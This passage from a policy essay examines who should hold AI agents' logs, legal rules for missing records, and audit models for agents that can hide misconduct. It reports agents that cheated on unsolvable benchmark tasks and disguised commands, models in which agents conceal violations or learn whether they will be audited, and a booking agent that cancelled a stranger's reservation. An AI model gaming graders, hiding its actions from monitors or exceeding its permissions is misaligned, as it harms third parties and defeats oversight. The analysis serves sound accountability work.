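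Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a company as dishonest as PIP might pass. Level 3 should expose most concealment, but they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They think that with enough investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

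OpenAI or Anthropic can afford certification, but a two-person company with an AI booking agent cannot. Small operators would need a cheaper certificate for a narrower claim, such as that their logging software sends a digest of every purchase to an outside witness.

Only level 4 expressly calls for tamper-evident logging across a company's systems. It would give auditors access to the evidence, but it doesn't assign the logs to a custodian. The other schemes don't either:

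| Scheme | What it covers | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies under 42001 | Not addressed |
| AIUC-1 | An agent chosen by its vendor | The vendor |
| HITRUST | Security of an AI system | The organisation, under its own policy |
| AI Assurance Level 4 | An advanced AI developer | No holder named |
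| Draft AI AGENT Act | Agents under standards approved by a recognised body | The agent's provider |

European law already provides a certification that could suit a custodian. Since 2024, the EU's rules on electronic identification and trust services have provided for *qualified electronic archiving*, in which an approved company preserves other people's electronic documents. An outside body must audit the company at least every two years. Courts presume that a document in the archive is unaltered and came from its stated source. If the company harms someone by breaching its duties, the law presumes that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise, so a harmed customer doesn't have to find proof of fault in the company's own files.

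An operator could deposit its agent's records in one of these archives. The presumptions would cover each document it deposited, but the rules wouldn't require the operator to deposit the order for the shirt.

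## What happens when the record is missing, and whether penalties are enough

Lawmakers could leave the shirt agent's log with its operator and make the operator lose the dispute if it can't produce the log. The operator would then have a reason to preserve it. Nobody would have to pay for an archive, and no outsider would hold a record of the household's shopping.

Courts need a rule for missing records because they have to reach a decision. Nian and colleagues allow an auditor to conclude that a record is insufficient. A judge who reaches the same conclusion still has to rule for one side, normally the defendant, because the claimant has the *burden of proof*. If the instruction "do not buy" has disappeared and the law has no rule for missing records, the operator can win because it lost its own record.

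### The jewel and the deleted email

An English court dealt with this problem in 1722, in *Armory v Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy found a piece of jewellery and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. Nobody could show the jury what the stones were worth. The judge told the jurors to assume that they were the finest that would fit, unless the goldsmith produced them. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*. It is one of four tools that courts can use:

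| Tool | What it does | In the shirt dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve | Makes a party stop deleting evidence once it expects a lawsuit | The operator suspends its 30-day deletion when the shopper threatens to sue |
| Court-ordered disclosure | Makes a party hand over relevant evidence | The shopper gets the instruction and the list of clicks |
| Adverse inference | Lets the court assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it | The court assumes that the log contained "do not buy" |
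| Presumption of fault | Makes a party disprove fault if it fails in one of its duties | The operator has to show that its agent worked properly |

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have preserved information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no stronger than necessary to repair that harm.

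The judge may go further only if the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against it.

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through mere negligence. The rule's drafters set a stricter standard partly because companies said they were preserving enormous amounts of data out of fear of sanctions. That concern was reasonable, and severe penalties for missing logs would likewise encourage operators to keep everyone's conversations for as long as possible. It would also be harsh to treat every accidental loss as an admission of guilt. Microsoft, for example, lost customers' security logs to a software bug in 2024.

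But the rule leaves an agent's operator several ways to avoid penalties. If the operator deletes conversations after 30 days and the shopper first complains on day 35, it has probably broken no duty to preserve them. If it deletes the log after the complaint, the shopper has to prove intent, and the best evidence of that is probably in the operator's own emails. The rule also doesn't require anyone to create a record, so an operator that expects disputes could do better by never logging approvals than by logging them and deleting them later.

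### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union law will soon be stricter for some kinds of harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on compensation for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December.

To get disclosure under Article 9, a person seeking compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as that is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help with a log of 90 messages between agents. The defendant can ask for evidence too, so a user who sues may have to hand over their own chat history.

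Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires. This presumption is much stronger than Rule 37(e) because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

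Suppose a household agent is asked to tidy an online photo album and deletes ten years of family pictures. The Directive counts the destruction of data as damage if nobody used the data professionally. The family could show that the pictures vanished while the agent was logged in, and the court could order the agent's maker to disclose the log. If the maker refused, it would have to prove that its agent was not defective.

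The outcome is less clear if the maker deleted the log before the family complained, because the log is then no longer at anyone's disposal. The Directive doesn't set a retention period. A claimant has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and the responsible company, while the log may last 30 days. The rule on excessive difficulty could still help the family, but they would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

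The Directive doesn't help the shirt buyer, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not an unwanted purchase. Only individuals can claim, so it also doesn't cover a company's loss when its treasury agent pays the wrong supplier. It makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, so a business that only uses another company's agent may fall outside it.

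A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, its help for claimants would have included court powers to request evidence from AI providers and, in some circumstances, a presumption that the AI caused the harm.

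The European Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission published its formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on national rules about evidence, which differ widely between countries.

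### Getting a log into court

A party that has kept its log still needs the court to accept it as evidence. For plain records this is fairly easy in the United States, where a qualified person can certify that a copy's digest matches the original. It is harder to get a court to accept an AI's opinion about a record. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review, some of them millions of tokens long, and used AI to read them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, give the cost as roughly $400,000 in API credits. If someone offered an AI-written summary of such transcripts in a trial, the other side couldn't cross-examine the AI.

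US rules require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. The rules contain much less about non-expert witnesses who repeat what an AI concluded. No rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, an example the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives in an abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

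Proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the standards for experts to machine-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a first version for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance that version. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's redraft refers to artificial intelligence instead and normally requires an expert to explain the system. In an accompanying note, the committee tells judges to look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator that had deleted its agent's logs could therefore find it harder to use the agent's conclusions in its own defence.

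Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

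The committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Anyone who calls a record an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of that, and the other side would then have to show that the record is probably genuine. This is sensible for videos, since otherwise anyone could delay a trial by claiming a video was fake. For agents' logs, the rule would favour whoever has a second copy. An operator could check a shopper's invented transcript against its own log, but a shopper without a log couldn't do the same if the operator invented one.

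### The Post Office's computer

Britain has already seen what happens when one side holds the records and courts assume those records are correct. From 1999, the Post Office made subpostmasters, who ran its branches, use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted, bringing about 700 prosecutions itself.

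English prosecutors who relied on computer evidence once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. The subpostmasters prosecuted on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could see their own screens, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of the system's faults.

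Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without it, a jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In a 2007 civil case, a judge held that Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, had to prove his branch's accounts wrong because he had signed them. He lost and owed the Post Office £321,000 in legal costs over a shortfall of about £26,000.

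Prosecutors had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. But the Post Office was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, so it decided what to disclose. In 2013 one of its barristers, Simon Clarke, warned it in writing after hearing of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults.

It took a lawsuit by 555 claimants to force the disclosure of enough internal records. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. The formal duty to disclose records did very little to help a subpostmaster acting alone.

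Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. A 2024 Act had quashed hundreds of convictions at once but left out cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 critics were still accusing it of delaying its review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

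A bank would repeat the English courts' mistake if it treated an operator's log as correct unless the shopper could disprove it. The presumption should work against the party that holds the records, at least until that party discloses them.

### A Tesla's crash data

In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy.

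In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it couldn't find this file. The families' lawyers hired a specialist who examined a copy of the car's memory and found traces showing that the car had uploaded the data. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied trying to hide it. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla challenged the verdict.

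The penalties worked in that Tesla lost badly, but they didn't produce the file. The specialist recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car because Tesla had not wiped the chip completely. When an agent runs in a data centre, outsiders have no such hardware to examine. The experiments on recovering an agent's identity from its writing suggest that little can replace a lost log. Like the chip, a digest of each log entry stored with an outsider could show that a missing record once existed.

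The families also had enough money at stake to justify five years of searching. For a $3,000 claim, a lawyer would probably have accepted Tesla's word.

### Cruise's video

In the third case, the evidence survived, but the company gave an incomplete account of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

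Cruise had video of the dragging, and its staff played it in meetings with regulators the next day but didn't mention the dragging. A poor internet connection may have kept some viewers from seeing it. The company's written report to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The fines that followed were small for a company of Cruise's size: $112,500 to the state utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the road safety agency and $500,000 in a criminal case. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

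The Cruise case shows that the threat of losing a licence can work better than the threat of a fine, but most AI agents don't need a licence. The case also shows how hard it is to establish intent. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise reported that the evidence didn't show that the company intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

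The regulators found out quickly because an injured woman was lying in the street and several agencies were comparing what they knew. In the Medicare breach, the victim didn't know for twelve weeks that there was anything to ask about.

### Audits of an agent that hides things

The economist Gary Becker's classic 1968 argument is that people obey rules when the expected punishment exceeds the gain from breaking them, so rare inspections can keep people honest if the punishment is large. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by Gans and Holden (2026), examines whether this still holds for an AI agent that can tamper with the evidence.

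Their model has two players, a *provider* and an agent. The provider trains the agent and sets its objective, the score the agent tries to maximise. The provider also commits in advance to a lottery that decides which check a piece of work will get, and to a sanction for violations. The agent then chooses an authorised or an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into concealment, for example by rewriting its command history.

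For any way of breaking the rules, the required audit rate works out as follows:

audit probability ≥ T ÷ S

S is the size of the sanction. T, the *deterrence threshold*, is the agent's net gain from the violation divided by the chance that an audit detects it despite concealment. If the agent has several options, T is the highest value among them.

Suppose a violation gains the agent 10 points after subtracting the points it spends on concealment, and an audit would still catch half of such violations. T is then 20. With a sanction of 1,000 points, auditing 2% of the work is enough. But if the agent can lose only the 10 points it would have earned for the task, the required audit probability is 200%, which is impossible.

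Now suppose the violation earns the agent 10 points and erasing every trace of it loses 4. The agent still gains 6, and an audit can't detect anything. T becomes infinite, so neither constant audits nor a sanction of a billion points will deter the agent. The provider has to protect the evidence, make concealment lose more points, or reduce the gain, for instance by giving the agent some credit for stopping.

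Rare random audits therefore deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task.

The second condition matters more when audits are rare. Suppose an agent can give up 2 points to find out whether its work will be audited, then gain 10 points by misbehaving if it won't be. In a simple version of the problem, the provider would have to audit at least 80% of the work to make this unprofitable, because the expected gain would then be at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A bigger sanction doesn't help, because an agent that knows an audit is coming will behave.

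Stricter auditing can also make the statistics misleading. The share of violators that an audit catches can fall, because some agents stop breaking the rules and those that continue hide their actions more carefully.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the agents expected disqualification at worst, so on a task they couldn't solve honestly, cheating never left them worse off than stopping. Such tasks were common. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

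The evidence was more reliable than the incentives. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, but OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Gans and Holden attribute the failures to the size of the sanction and to the use of a grader fixed in advance, which the agents could try to learn about.

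Gans and Holden's argument is theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that they don't test their proposed controls in a working company network. Gans and Holden also accept that a penalty on paper may not change what an agent prefers.

Hochberg has a more pessimistic model, in which training with penalties can itself teach concealment. If a monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, the agent gains more by hiding its cheating than by cheating openly, unless hiding itself subtracts more than 70% of the reward. On an unsolvable task, if cheating and hiding each subtract 5% of the reward, the monitor must detect over 90% of concealed cheating to stop it. A penalty beyond losing the reward can help, but in one of Hochberg's examples it has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't work out how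 large the penalty must be from a monitor that misses the cheating.

Hochberg would remove the reward for cheating where possible, reward honest reports that a task can't be solved, and compare the training monitor with an independent one. Developers hold the evidence about whether a fix worked, so Hochberg also calls for them to report incidents, fixes and independent checks to an outside body.

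### A penalty has to cost more than the case

Gans and Holden write about a provider policing its agent, but a court policing an operator faces a similar problem:

| Condition | Developer checking its agent | Court checking an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence survives | The developer can store logs where the agent can't reach them | The operator can usually reach its own logs |
| The check comes as a surprise | The developer can choose at random after the work is done | A complaint warns the operator before any court sees the log |
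| The sanction can grow | The developer can set any number | The operator can lose only what it owns |

The second row is a reason to prefer records that leave the operator's control while the agent is working. The first and third rows show why it isn't enough for the operator to lose the case when a record is missing.

Suppose an operator faces a claim for $100,000 and its log proves the claimant right. It pays $100,000 if it produces the log, and the same amount if it deletes the log and the court presumes that the log supported the claim. Deletion leaves it no worse off, and better off if the court fails to notice. If there is a 60% chance that the court applies the presumption, an operator that deletes the log expects to pay only $60,000. The court would have to add a penalty of about $67,000 to make deletion unprofitable, because 60% of $167,000 is roughly $100,000.

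American law also has penalties beyond those imposed within the case. Since 2002, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors must prove intent, and they are unlikely to investigate a shopping agent.

A company can also adapt to a penalty. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman model a firm that responds to punishment by redesigning its violation, so the regulator has to detect it all over again. If the law caps the penalty, the firm in their model may keep doing this. An operator fined for deleting approval records might stop keeping them.

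An outside witness makes a penalty for missing records much more effective at little cost. The law could require the operator to send the witness a digest of each important record. If the operator later couldn't produce one of those records, it would lose the disputed point unless it could show a good reason, and the claimant wouldn't have to prove intent. Lawmakers could limit this rule to purchases, payments and other serious actions, so that operators had no reason to keep everything else.

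With this addition, penalties can replace outside storage of the content when the operator is solvent and someone who knows about the harm can afford to pursue it. This works, for example, when two companies dispute a payment between their treasury agents, because both have lawyers and the bank's records show that a payment took place. It also works when a regulator investigates a large lender's loan agent, provided that the lender holds the log. NYU Stern warns that the next company to face an incident like OpenAI's will probably not have developed its own agent, and may be a bank running a licensed model on infrastructure it doesn't control. The bank would need a contract that secures the logs, because a penalty can't make it produce something it never had.

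### Insolvent, anonymous and too small to sue

An operator close to bankruptcy has little to fear from a fine because, like the agents that believed they were already disqualified, it has nothing more to lose. It may delete the log or stop paying for storage. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries use special schemes to compensate victims of insolvent companies, but it doesn't require them to set any up, and a scheme would still need evidence of what happened. For agents that move large sums, someone other than the operator has to hold a readable copy of the log.

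Penalties also depend on identifying who is responsible. In November 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents (Neely, 2026, *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*). But only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible person, according to Tech Policy Press.

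The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this problem. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, the victim can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. Some online marketplaces face the same rule. This gives sellers a reason to know whose agents they sell, but it doesn't help against a person who downloads a free AI agent and runs it from a rented server. Only a platform that checked its customers' identities beforehand could identify that person.

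Penalties are less likely to deter deletion when the loss is small, as with the $30 shirt. Suppose an operator saves $30 each time it deletes an unfavorable log, and one shopper in a thousand sues. Each successful lawsuit would have to cost the operator $30,000 to make deletion unprofitable, and a small claims court wouldn't award anything close to that for a shirt.

Card disputes offer a cheaper way to apply a penalty. A merchant that doesn't answer a disputed charge with evidence before the deadline normally loses the money, and the customer doesn't need a lawyer. Payment networks could extend this rule to operators, which would have to produce the user's signed approval within, say, ten days or refund the purchase. An operator couldn't avoid the refund by failing to log the order, because the network would have its own record of the charge.

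That would settle most shirt disputes without a custodian, but it works only where a payment network can reverse the charge. Holistic AI (2026) describes an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list and couldn't undo it. That person lost a place in the class, had no charge to dispute, and may never have learned that an agent was responsible. The gym's booking log was probably the only record outside the user's control, and the gym had no particular reason to keep it.
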